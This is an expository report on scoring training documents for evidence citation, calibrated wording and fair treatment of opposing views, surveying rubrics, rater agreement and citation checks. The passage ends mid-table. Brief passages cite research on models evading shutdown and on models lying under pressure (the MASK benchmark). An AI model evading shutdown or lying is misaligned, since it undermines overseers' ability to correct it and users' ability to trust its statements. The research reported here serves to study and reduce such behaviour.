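# Scoring documents for epistemic virtues: evidence citation, hedging and fair treatment of opposing views

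## What is being scored, and why

A large language model is a program that produces text; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. It gets its abilities from training on a corpus, a very large collection of documents, most of them copied from the web. Developers rarely train on everything they collect. Software scores each document, and the score determines whether the document is left out of training, used once or used several times. These scores usually measure educational value or some general notion of quality. Developers could also score documents for epistemic virtues, which are features of a text's reasoning that help readers believe what the evidence supports.

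Three epistemic virtues are obvious candidates for scoring. A writer cites evidence well when the sources or reasons on the page support the claim and a reader could check that they do. Wording is calibrated when the writer states each claim as firmly as the evidence allows. A writer treats opposing views fairly by stating them in a form their holders would accept and giving them the weight their evidence warrants, which may be very little. The hope behind scoring is that training a model on more text with these virtues would make it more honest.

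### How a model learns from a corpus

Training begins with pretraining, a single exercise repeated an enormous number of times. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm compares this guess with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the real one would have had a higher probability. Over the whole corpus, training pushes down the sum of

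−log p(next token | the tokens before it)

taken at every position in every document. The sum has no term for truth. A confident error on a web forum counts exactly as much as an accurate sentence of the same length, and a document that appears seven times in the training data counts seven times.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates how much a language model must learn to predict text well. A model can reliably continue a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution only if it has picked up the method of long multiplication. To continue a forum argument, it needs some model of the people arguing, including their aims and style. The paper likens the base model, which pretraining produces, to an author who can write many characters. A corpus contains both careful and careless reasoners, so a good base model should be able to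 continue text by either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining learns the distribution of language in a corpus, and that any real corpus contains errors and half-truths.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on sample answers, reward outputs they like and penalise ones they don't, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and loosely defines it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and typically longer than post-training, that uses more specialised text with some general text mixed in.

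*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole run of this kind for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining used 100 billion. Most of the midtraining text was mathematics, code, question-and-answer material and worked reasoning, much of it machine-written. A little over a quarter was web pages. Document scores are used in pretraining and midtraining, because post-training uses mostly dialogues and set tasks.

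### What developers do with a score

The simplest use of a score is as a cut-off. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small open model whose developers kept only the pages with an educational score of at least 3 from one large web collection. This left roughly a quarter of the pages, and the developers then trained the model without repeating any document.

Ettinger and colleagues used a more graded method. After removing duplicates, which cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, they sorted the remainder into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 tiers of quality. For each topic, they then drew a curve that sets how many copies of each tier go into the training data. In their published example, the bottom 40% of documents is left out, the top 5% is included seven times, and the rest falls in between. If the middle 55% were included once, the top 5% would supply 35 parts in 90, or 39%, of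 the text on that topic. Upweighting means giving chosen documents a larger share of the training data, either by repeating them or by sampling them more often.

What a score measures depends on how it was built. The *Olmo 3* quality score came from a small classifier trained to distinguish collections of explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so a page scores well if it resembles a helpful answer. The classifier doesn't check whether the page's sources support its claims. The same kind of pipeline could score epistemic virtues, with a small annotator model reproducing a larger model's grades across the corpus, but someone would first have to specify what the grades are for.

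### True, sincere, calibrated, or merely careful in appearance

"Honest text" can mean at least four things: its claims are true, the writer believes them (sincerity), its stated confidence fits the evidence (calibration), or it shows outward signs of careful reasoning, such as references and qualifications. People confuse these because they often occur together.

Imagine three people writing about the cause of stomach ulcers in 1975. A medical journalist reads the trials and cites them accurately, reports that most specialists blame excess acid, says they are "probably" right, and fairly presents the view of the few doctors who suspect an infection. A pamphleteer announces, on a hunch, that germs are certainly to blame. An antacid manufacturer privately doubts the product but prints a brochure that promises a permanent cure and cites forty studies, none of which found one. In the 1980s,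 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers.

| Text of 1975 | True conclusion | Sincere writer | Confidence fits the evidence | Signs of careful reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's article | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pamphlet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manufacturer's brochure | No | No | No | Yes |

The article is the one worth learning from, even though its conclusion is false. Ranking the documents by truth would put the pamphlet first, and counting footnotes would favour the brochure.

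The article can be calibrated even though it got the answer wrong, because calibration is a property of many claims together. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) gives the usual definition, that a system claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If the journalist's "probably" means about 80%, then one in five such claims should turn out false, and a writer whose "probably" claims always came true would be hedging too much. A scorer therefore can't judge calibration by whether a single claim came true, and has to either look at a long record or judge whether the wording fitted the evidence available when the author wrote.

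Calibration in a document also depends on its wording, which should show how likely each claim is to be right. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that has an internal confidence of 70% in each of fifty trivia answers and gets thirty-five right, but phrases every one as "The answer is X". The model's internal confidence matches its accuracy, but its wording misleads the reader because it presents every answer as certain. This is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often real models do this.

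A true statement can also be dishonest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) points out that an honest mistake is still honest, and repeats an older example of a dishonest truth. John asks Mary, whom he has just started seeing, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A checker that looked only at her sentence would pass it. A document can mislead in the same way by selecting accurate facts, which is one reason to score how a writer treats opposing views as well as whether each statement has support.

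### Markers and substance

Markers are visible features of wording or layout that usually go with a virtue, such as the brochure's footnotes or the phrases "may", "the evidence suggests" and "critics argue". Substance is whether the virtue is really there, meaning that the source supports the claim, the doubt fits the evidence, and opponents would recognise the view described as their own.

The difference matters because footnotes are much easier to count than to check. A very simple program can count them, but to find out whether a footnote is any good, somebody has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim. A corpus contains billions of documents, so there is pressure to build scorers that rely on markers instead. Markers are somewhat informative, since writers who cite nothing usually have less to cite, and a rough correlation would be enough for some purposes. But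 a score built on markers can't separate the journalist from the manufacturer, which is its purpose.

Some markers undermine the virtue they suggest. A writer who says that smoking "may possibly" cause cancer is hedging but poorly calibrated, because the evidence supports a much firmer statement. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for tools that help people judge what to trust, includes tests of epistemic virtue for AI systems that would penalise "hedging that hides commitments". It also proposes a checker for whether a cited paper says what the citing text claims. Both tools try to assess substance rather than markers, but neither would be cheap to run over a corpus.

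Askell and colleagues made the same distinction for models in 2021. They argued that an honest assistant has to be honest about what it knows, and that simply imitating the answers expected from "a seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough. But pretraining most directly teaches models to imitate.

### Why look for good reasoning as well as bad

Much filtering of training text removes spam, duplicates and harmful material. Developers could also delete manipulative text, which may well be worth doing, but this would not supply examples of good reasoning. Most of the remaining web text would be product listings, match reports, recipes and chat, which are not manipulative but teach little about weighing evidence.

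Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a corpus is manipulative and 2% is carefully reasoned. Deleting all the manipulative text raises the careful share to about 2.2%. Keeping the manipulative text and including each careful document five times raises it to about 9%. Evans and colleagues suggested in *Truthful AI* (2021) that training a model to imitate curated and annotated text might make it more truthful.

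Experiments on a related subject support the general idea. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues found that filtering out text about AI cut a model's rate of choosing misaligned actions, such as evading shutdown, from 45% to 31%, while adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems cut it to 9%. Their documents described how AI systems act, so documents that merely reason well may not have a similar effect.

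### What honesty would mean in a model

A text can have a virtue without anyone settling what the text "believes", but that question is harder to avoid with a model, and researchers have answered it in several ways. *Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that avoids stating falsehoods. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test around this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave a model a reason to say something false, then asked it the same question several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less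 honest (−0.60). *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) instead uses "honesty" to mean a match between a model's confidence and its actual ability to answer correctly.

For judging training text, the most useful definition combines these strands: a model is honest if its statements, and the confidence they express, are supported by the information it has. An honest model can still be wrong, as the journalist was. The definition also catches a failure that a test for lies would miss. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Under the rules of *The MASK Benchmark*, a model this inconsistent has no belief about the date, so its answers don't count as lies. But nothing the model had learned supported any of the dates, and it should have answered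 that it didn't know.

Defining honesty by information instead of belief also addresses a worry Evans and colleagues raised, that a system held only to its beliefs would drift towards believing whatever was convenient to say. Such a system would still fail the definition, because its information would not have changed. Mary fails it too, provided the standard applies to John's question and not just to what she said. The definition is narrower than the one Nejati-Mehr and colleagues defend, which counts an act as honest insofar as it gives others good reason to trust the agent to cooperate. Their definition covers keeping promises and playing fair, which matter, but training on well-argued documents has no obvious bearing on them.

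The case for scoring documents this way depends on whether the scores track substance and whether a model trained on high-scoring text becomes more honest. These questions are separate, because even with a perfect scorer the model would only be trained to predict text, and it could learn how careful people write without learning when their care is warranted. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

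A corpus without errors would not make a model accurate either. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, base models will produce errors even when the training text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. A model can still be honest by saying when it doesn't know, but its wording must then reflect how much it knows, and current models do this unevenly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examines 13 models on 11 datasets and estimates a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely its other answers to the same question contradict that sentence. The confidence behind a phrase such as "I think" shifted from one task to the next, and within a task, different phrases stood for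 much the same level of confidence.

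## What argument-quality taxonomies and credibility checklists count as good reasoning

A developer who wants to score documents for good reasoning can borrow existing definitions. Argumentation theorists have broken argument quality into parts, political scientists grade speeches in parliament, and health researchers and journalists have written checklists for readers. Nobody designed these schemes for training data, and most of them mix the epistemic virtues with other qualities, such as persuasiveness or politeness.

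### The fifteen dimensions

The fullest scheme is in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and merges them into 15 dimensions. Later researchers have adopted this scheme more than any other, according to a review of 103 datasets, *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025).

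The three broad dimensions are cogency, which concerns logic; effectiveness, which concerns persuasion; and reasonableness, which concerns whether a text helps people settle a disagreement. Eleven narrower dimensions fall under these, and the fifteenth dimension is overall quality. "Local" refers to a single argument and "global" to the discussion of the whole issue.

| Broad dimension | Narrower dimension | A text does well if |
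|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | its premises are rationally worthy of belief |
| | Local relevance | its premises count for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | its premises together make the conclusion rational to draw |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | it conveys its arguments in a way that makes the author worthy of belief |
| | Emotional appeal | it stirs emotions that open the audience to its arguments |
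| | Clarity | its language is correct, mostly unambiguous and no more complex than necessary |
| | Appropriateness | its language supports credibility and emotion, and is in proportion to the issue |
| | Arrangement | it presents issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | the audience accepts the arguments as worth considering, and the way they are put |
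| | Global relevance | it helps people reach a conclusion on the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | it adequately rebuts the counterarguments one could anticipate |

Premises need only be acceptable, not true, because the truth is often unclear when people argue. Overall effectiveness means persuading the audience or confirming what it already thinks. This definition of effectiveness made sense for a survey of everything people mean by a good argument, since persuading is one of the purposes of arguing, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to reward honesty.

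### Where the three virtues fit

Citing evidence falls mostly under cogency. A cogent argument has premises that a reader has reason to believe, and they are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to establish it. But none of the definitions requires a rater to look outside the document to check whether a cited source exists or supports the claim.

Calibrated wording has no dimension of its own. Local sufficiency comes closest, because a stronger conclusion needs more support. Three small trials may be enough for "this drug probably helps" but too few for "this drug works". Scoring sufficiency therefore penalizes overclaiming but not excessive hedging. "Smoking may possibly cause cancer" would get the top score because the evidence is more than sufficient for that claim.

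Fairness to opponents falls under global sufficiency, which is about rebutting objections, but a writer can rebut an objection without stating it fairly. If the writer rebuts a weak version, a rater who has never met the stronger one will probably find the rebuttal adequate. A writer who admits that an objection is partly right has not rebutted it, and may lose marks for candour. Global acceptability helps a little, because opponents in the audience will reject a caricature of their view, but an audience that already agrees with the writer will accept it.

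Credibility and appropriateness are designed to reward how a text presents its case. Appropriate language, for example, is defined as language that helps the author seem believable and stirs the right feelings. The antacid manufacturer's brochure, with its confident tone and forty irrelevant studies, could score well on both. Developers could mostly avoid this problem by using only the dimensions they need, but a single "quality" score also reflects persuasiveness. In the corpus that Wachsmuth and colleagues annotated, overall quality correlated with effectiveness at 0.81, nearly as strongly as with cogency (0.84) and reasonableness (0.86). Cogency and effectiveness also correlated with each other at 0.81. We can't tell from these correlations whether cogent arguments persuade more people or raters form one general impression and apply it to every dimension.

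### Scoring one paragraph

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind found in a local newspaper's letters page:

> Our town should cut its speed limit to 20 mph. In the year after Milford did so, injuries on its roads fell from 60 to 45 (County Road Report, p. 12). Some drivers complain about longer journeys, but they are just impatient. A lower limit here will undoubtedly save lives.

On the three-point scale that Wachsmuth and colleagues used, where 3 is high, a reader might score it like this:

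| Dimension | Score | Narrower scores | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 2 | Acceptability 3, relevance 3, sufficiency 1 | The figures look sound and bear on the question, but they cover one town and one year, and count injuries, not deaths |
| Effectiveness | 2 | Credibility 3, clarity 3, arrangement 3, appropriateness 2, emotional appeal 2 | Exact numbers and a page reference inspire trust; the jibe at drivers costs a little |
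| Reasonableness | 2 | Relevance 3, acceptability 2, sufficiency 1 | The drivers' objection appears but gets no answer |
| Overall quality | 2 | | |

Another reader could reasonably move several of these scores by a point. The writer clearly cites evidence, overstates what it shows and insults the other side, but the middling total doesn't show this pattern. A drop from 60 injuries to 45 could easily be chance, so "undoubtedly" is far too strong. If the last sentence read "would probably reduce injuries here", local sufficiency might rise to 2 and the other narrower scores would barely move. If page 12 of the report actually gave a fall from 60 to 58, no score would change unless the rater looked it up.

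### How far raters agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues tested the taxonomy on 320 short posts from debate websites, covering 16 issues such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. In a pilot, seven of the paper's authors scored 20 comments and agreed very little. After they discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, three of them scored the 320 posts. All three considered 304 of the posts to be arguments.

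They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between raters' scores for the same text. Expected disagreement is what that average would be if the scores were shuffled at random among the texts. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On an ordered scale, scores of 1 and 3 count as a larger disagreement than scores of 1 and 2. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying only on data that score above about 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between about 0.67 and 0.8.

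The taxonomy's alpha values ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. These values overstate agreement among the three raters, because each was calculated from only the two who agreed most on that dimension. When Romberg and colleagues recomputed alpha for all three, it fell from 0.51 to 0.44 for overall quality and from 0.44 to 0.37 for cogency.

Plain percentages look much better, partly because raters often agree by chance. If three people picked at random from three scores, at least two would match 78% of the time. At least two of the three raters gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension.

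Global sufficiency, the dimension nearest to fair treatment of opponents, shows why the correction for chance matters. All three raters agreed on it for 44.7% of texts, the highest share for any dimension, yet its alpha was only 0.27. Most posts contained no rebuttal, so 231 of the 304 got the lowest score, and raters could agree often without distinguishing well between stronger and weaker posts. Only one post got the top score from a majority, so a developer training a fairness scorer on this corpus would have one good example. That post opposed a ban on plastic bottles, answered the pollution objection by pointing to compostable bottles, and ended with two web links.

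### Bad instructions or different readers

Low agreement between raters can mean that the task is badly explained, or that sensible people differ. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, found evidence for the first explanation. They had raters score only overall quality and the three broad dimensions, and turned the narrower dimensions into guiding questions. They then gave 200 of the original debate posts to crowdworkers and compared the average of ten votes with the original expert scores. Alpha was 0.46 for cogency and 0.48 for reasonableness, compared with 0.27 and 0.13 for an earlier crowd that scored the same posts with different instructions.

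They then built a corpus of 5,285 arguments, scored by trained linguists, crowdworkers or both. Agreement between the two groups on overall quality was 0.53 for answers on a question-and-answer site, 0.33 for restaurant reviews and 0.19 for debate posts. Irony sometimes made scoring difficult. In a pilot, three linguists gave scores of 1, 5 and 2 out of 5 for effectiveness to a post that defended censorship by praising "Our Leader" and mentioning firing squads.

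Romberg and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They hold that several assessments of an argument can be valid at once, and that a majority vote discards the minority's. They compared three groups who had scored the 2017 posts. On overall quality, alpha was 0.44 among the experts, 0.23 among a group of students, 0.14 among a crowd, and 0.12 for all three groups pooled. They also calculated that a model that perfectly reproduced the experts' average scores would still miss the students' average by 0.69 points per text on the three-point scale. The experts' and students' averages were close to unrelated.

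This is strong evidence that a scorer learns the standards of whoever labelled its training data. It is weaker evidence that the labellers' disagreement is legitimate because, as Romberg and colleagues acknowledge, they did not separate differences of view from mistakes. They point out that even the experts who devised the taxonomy disagreed, which suggests that training labellers more wouldn't remove the disagreement.

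Low agreement between raters is probably more of a problem for some epistemic virtues than for others. We should expect raters to disagree about whether an argument is effective, because persuasion depends on the reader. If they disagree about whether a report gives the figure that a writer attributes to it, they can check the report. Whether the figure is enough to support the conclusion is somewhere in between. The low alphas are therefore a better reason to ask narrower questions than to give up on scoring.

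A scorer can also predict human ratings without detecting any of the qualities that the raters were supposed to judge. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained simple models to predict the experts' scores from the text alone. A model that used only measures of length, such as counts of words and sentences, had an average error of 0.36 points on overall quality, compared with 0.45 for guessing the mean every time and 0.37 for a model with all eight kinds of feature. Longer posts tended to get better scores. Some good reasoning does need more words, but a word count doesn't measure the reasoning itself.

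### Language models as judges of argument

Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, proposed teaching language models the theories of argument and the setting in which they apply, to make their assessments more reliable. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested how closely models match human judgement when comparing two arguments at a time. People, at least, usually find comparing arguments easier than giving each a mark out of five.

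They used a collection by Gienapp et al. (2020) of 1,271 arguments, in which crowdworkers had chosen the better of two arguments many thousands of times. A method called the Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each argument *i* a strength γᵢ, fitted so that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ)

matches the recorded choices as well as possible. An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four.

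The best of 12 openly available models, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the human on 53% of pairs. Always answering "A" would have matched 47%, and answering at random 36%. The paper reports the model's agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, another measure corrected for chance, and calls it moderate. But it also gives kappas of 0.41 to 0.44 for always answering "A" and about 0.29 for guessing. Under the usual formula, a judge who always gives the same answer gets 0, so the published figures can't be interpreted on kappa's usual scale. The rankings are better evidence that the model partly tracked human judgment. Its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.48, compared with 0.12 for always answering "A".

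Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would agree, and 53% may be closer to the human level than it looks. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026, which would probably do better. The experiment doesn't settle whether theory helps. Adding the taxonomy's narrower questions to the prompt raised Llama's agreement from 52.3% to 52.4%, but the models had to reply with a single label and couldn't work through the questions in writing. The added questions were also much less than the systematic instruction that the 2024 proposal called for.

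### Grading debates and advising patients

Researchers who study deliberation, or how groups discuss decisions, start from how participants conduct the discussion. Their best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for coding parliamentary speeches. Coders record how fully a speaker justifies a demand, whether the justification appeals to the common good, and how much respect the speaker shows. The grades for handling counterarguments, from lowest to highest, are ignoring them, mentioning them only to belittle them, mentioning them neutrally, and openly granting that they have value.

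That last scale measures fair treatment more closely than global sufficiency does, because a speaker gets credit for conceding a point. The justification grades are less useful. They depend on how many reasons a speaker gives and whether each one connects to the demand, so a speaker can get the top grade by giving two complete but false reasons.

Researchers who study deliberation also value qualities that have little to do with evidence. Romberg and colleagues list seven criteria common to many frameworks: rationality, interactivity, equality, civility, concern for the common good, constructiveness, and room for other forms of communication such as storytelling. Equality means that all sides have the same chance to take part, which a lone document can't show, and none of the 103 datasets in their review measured it. Civility is easy to confuse with fairness, but an article's politeness doesn't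 show whether it states an opponent's view accurately.

DISCERN, a questionnaire from the late 1990s for judging written information about medical treatments, comes closest to measuring the three virtues. It has 16 questions, most of them answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Separate questions ask whether it is clear what sources the writer used, whether the text is balanced and unbiased, and whether it refers to areas of uncertainty. Its designers wanted patients without medical training to be able to use it, so they made it less thorough. Its handbook warns that DISCERN can't establish whether the underlying evidence is accurate, because that would require checking other sources.

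The manufacturer's brochure could score well on sources because it lists forty, but it would score badly on balance and uncertainty because it promises a permanent cure. Asking about several virtues separately catches some texts that would pass on one question alone. A manufacturer could get around this by adding the sentence "results may vary" and a paragraph on rival remedies. The question about uncertainty only requires a text to mention doubt, which is easier than expressing doubt that fits the evidence.

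### What forty articles can show

The Credibility Coalition, a group of researchers and journalists, tried to find out which features of a news article are associated with credibility. *A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018) divided the group's indicators into content indicators, which a reader can judge from the article alone, and context indicators, which require outside sources or information about the article. Six annotators applied 16 indicators to 40 widely shared articles on subjects such as vaccines and climate science (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*). Experts in those subjects separately rated each article's credibility from 1 to 5.

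The eight content indicators include two of the three virtues, evidence citation (as citation of organisations and studies) and hedging (as calibration of confidence). The other six indicators are quotes from outside experts, clickbait titles, whether the title represents the article, logical fallacies, tone and inference. There is no separate indicator for fair treatment of opposing views. Whether an article represents its sources accurately counts as a context indicator, because checking it requires reading the sources.

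The researchers then used backward stepwise regression, which starts with all the indicators and repeatedly discards the one that adds least to the prediction, until each remaining one adds enough to keep. According to Srba and colleagues, this removed citation and calibration, leaving only clickbait titles and slippery-slope reasoning among the content indicators. A slippery-slope argument claims without good grounds that one step will lead to disaster.

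Citation and calibration may still matter despite these results. With 40 articles, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If citing studies correlated with credibility at 0.3, the indicator would be useful across billions of pages, but a study of this size would miss the correlation about half the time. Stepwise regression also discards indicators that overlap. If articles with clickbait titles also tend to overstate their findings, the model can drop calibration because the title provides much of the same information, even though calibration still matters to the reader.

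The two predictors kept in the model should also be treated with caution. The reported F statistic of 13.97 implies that together they account for about 43% of the variation in the experts' ratings, assuming that all 40 articles entered the model. That is a large share, but a model whose predictors were chosen using the data usually does worse on new data. The study is best read as a proof of concept, which is how Zhang and colleagues presented it.

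Later research summarised by Srba and colleagues gives citation some support. One team had language models detect credibility signals in news stories, and 12 of 19 signals were statistically associated with whether a story was true. Expert citation helped identify false entertainment stories, while the credibility of the source mattered more in politics. In another study, journalists and scientists rated 50 articles on climate science differently because they applied different criteria. Expert credibility ratings, the standard used in such studies, therefore depend partly on which experts a researcher asks.

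The wording of an indicator can matter as much as the sample. *How Annotation Enables Machine Learning*, an article from the annotation software maker Hypothesis, describes a related task in which people highlight places where a news story acknowledges uncertainty. Software could learn from those highlights to find expressions of doubt, but not to assess calibration, because the highlights don't record whether the doubt was warranted.

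### From one argument to a whole web page

Most of these ratings apply to short texts already identified as arguments. Lauscher and colleagues kept posts of 70 to 200 words, and for the question-and-answer site they used only posts that a majority of ten raters had labelled argumentative. They also removed any post from that site that contained a web address, so a scorer can't learn from those posts how to judge links to evidence. Most web pages don't argue for anything, and "adequately rebuts counterarguments" makes no sense for a recipe. A rubric for whole pages needs a way to record that a virtue doesn't apply, or a recipe could get the same low score as a dishonest essay.

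A page that argues usually makes many claims of uneven quality. A health article might support twenty-nine of its thirty claims well but give no support for the other, that readers should stop taking their medicine. Averaging the claims' scores would rank the article near the top, while scoring by the worst claim would give almost every long document a low score. Weighting claims by how much the conclusion depends on them seems the most defensible method, but the rater must first work out the structure of the whole article. Wachsmuth and colleagues treat cogency as a property of single arguments, so scoring a page for cogency requires some rule like these for combining scores. Reasonableness applies more naturally to a whole piece of argumentation.

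Calibration also depends on how the parts of a document fit together. An article can announce a cure in its headline and mention only in paragraph twenty that the study involved mice. Even if every sentence near the end is well calibrated, most readers will come away misled. The Credibility Coalition's indicator for whether a title represents its article covers this kind of mismatch, which a rater could not see in a single extracted argument.

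A page may have several authors. News sites print readers' comments under their reports, and a forum thread can present both sides of a question fairly even if every post in it is one-sided. A developer has to choose whether to score the thread or the post. Scoring posts separately would penalize each one for ignoring the other side, even when the next reply supplies the missing argument.

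## Citing evidence

A cited source may not exist, may say something different from the claim, or may be too weak to support it. A reader can detect only some of these faults from the document alone.

### A ladder of evidence

The letter about speed limits cited "County Road Report, p. 12" for a fall in injuries from 60 to 45. We can ask five questions about that citation, in order, because a citation that fails one question usually can't pass the later ones.

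| Rung | Question | The letter | What a scorer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Does the writer name a source for the claim? | Yes | The page |
| Findable | Does the reference give enough detail to look the source up? | Mostly: it has a title and page number but no year | The page |
| Real | Does the source exist? | Unknown | A search or a working link |
| Supporting | Does the source say what the writer claims? | Unknown: page 12 might give 60 to 58 | The text of the source |
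| Sufficient | Is the evidence strong enough for the claim? | No: one town and one year can't justify "undoubtedly" | The source, and some knowledge of the field |

"Findable" and "real" are separate rungs because a writer can invent a reference complete with author, year and page number, and language models sometimes do. A scorer that sees only the document can tell whether a citation meets the two lowest rungs. It can also rule out the top rung for some citations, as it could here, but it can't confirm that a citation reaches it. This limit is not strict, since a large model may have memorized what a famous study found, but it won't have memorized a county road report.

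Even basic citation checks can distinguish between pages. In *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information*, Harder, Velasco and colleagues (2015) scored the references in 5,000 Wikipedia articles. Quality was reasonably high overall but varied considerably between articles, especially when the score gave weight to standard digital identifiers and to whether a reader could access the source.

### Kinds of evidence

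Researchers who study arguments commonly label evidence as a study, a statistic, expert testimony or an anecdote. To support the claim that night shifts damage sleep, a writer could cite a trial that moved nurses between day and night shifts (a study), the share of night workers who report insomnia (a statistic), the opinion of a sleep researcher (expert testimony), or a brother who hasn't slept properly since he started working nights (an anecdote). The labels overlap, because most studies report statistics and experts often cite studies.

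To detect these types automatically, researchers have people label passages by hand, then train a classifier on the labels. The classifier can use many cues in the wording, such as percentages, "a survey of", "according to", professional titles and first-person stories. The type matters to a scorer because it affects what the evidence can establish. The brother's insomnia shows that the problem can follow a change of shift, but not that the problem is common.

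The type of evidence an article cites doesn't determine its quality. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang et al., 2020) sorts the reasons that scientists and journalists gave for their differing ratings of climate articles. The categories include expert quotes, credible studies and data, but also citing bad science. When the scientists complained about an article's evidence, their rating was about one point lower on a five-point scale. The journalists' ratings depended more on the publication's reputation.

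It is also hard to tell whether a piece of evidence supports the argument. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested language models on this with a codebook of nine ways news articles exploit readers' mental shortcuts. One is "authority bias", where an article relies on an expert's standing in place of evidence. Another is a personal story told without the figures that would put it in context. Two trained annotators labelled 50 articles, and a third person reviewed the labels. Six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, then did the same task after seeing ten labelled examples.

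The models marked authority bias in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the human labels. Many of their mistakes seem to come from the wording of the passages. Of the passages they marked that the humans had left entirely unmarked, 59% contained a term such as "expert" or "according to", compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. In one article, all six models flagged a sentence that simply attributed a fact to a public health agency. A scorer that does this would penalize ordinary attribution. Better instructions might help, because the models had one-line definitions while the annotators had the full codebook.

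### Which sentences need a citation

Three citations may be enough for one page and too few for another, so a scorer also needs to know how many claims need a source. In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) studied which claims need one on Wikipedia, whose rules require editors to support material with reliable sources. They analysed the rules in three languages and asked 36 editors to explain their decisions about individual sentences.

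The resulting list has eight reasons to cite: quotations, statistics, controversial claims, opinions, claims about private lives, scientific claims, historical facts that aren't common knowledge, and "other". The five reasons not to cite include common knowledge, a source already given nearby, and the plot of the book or film that the article is about. Editors then applied the list to new sentences. Roughly 80% of the sentences they thought needed a citation fell under historical facts, quotations, or scientific claims.

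Redi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a sentence has a citation, using 10,000 sentences with citations and 10,000 without from Wikipedia's Featured Articles, which editors rate as the site's best. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that have citations with the share of sentences with citations that the classifier flags.

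That is a high score, but the labels record whether editors cited a claim, which doesn't always match whether it needed a citation. Earlier research that Redi and colleagues describe found that editors mainly add citations to protect text they expect someone to delete. The uncited examples also came only from paragraphs with no citations, which probably made them easier to recognise than uncited sentences among cited ones.

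A scorer could use such a classifier to calculate what share of the sentences that need a source have one. A health page with 20 such sentences, 15 of them cited, would score 75%. If a page has no sentences that need a source, as a recipe might not, the virtue doesn't apply. This share measures only the most basic level of citing evidence, whether a citation is present, because false citations count as much as sound ones.

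Readers and models don't fully agree about where citations belong. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should get a citation. Only one person judged each pair. People favoured medical claims most strongly. The best of the 11 models tested chose the same sentence as the human 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

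| Sentence type | How often people chose it | Model furthest from people | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
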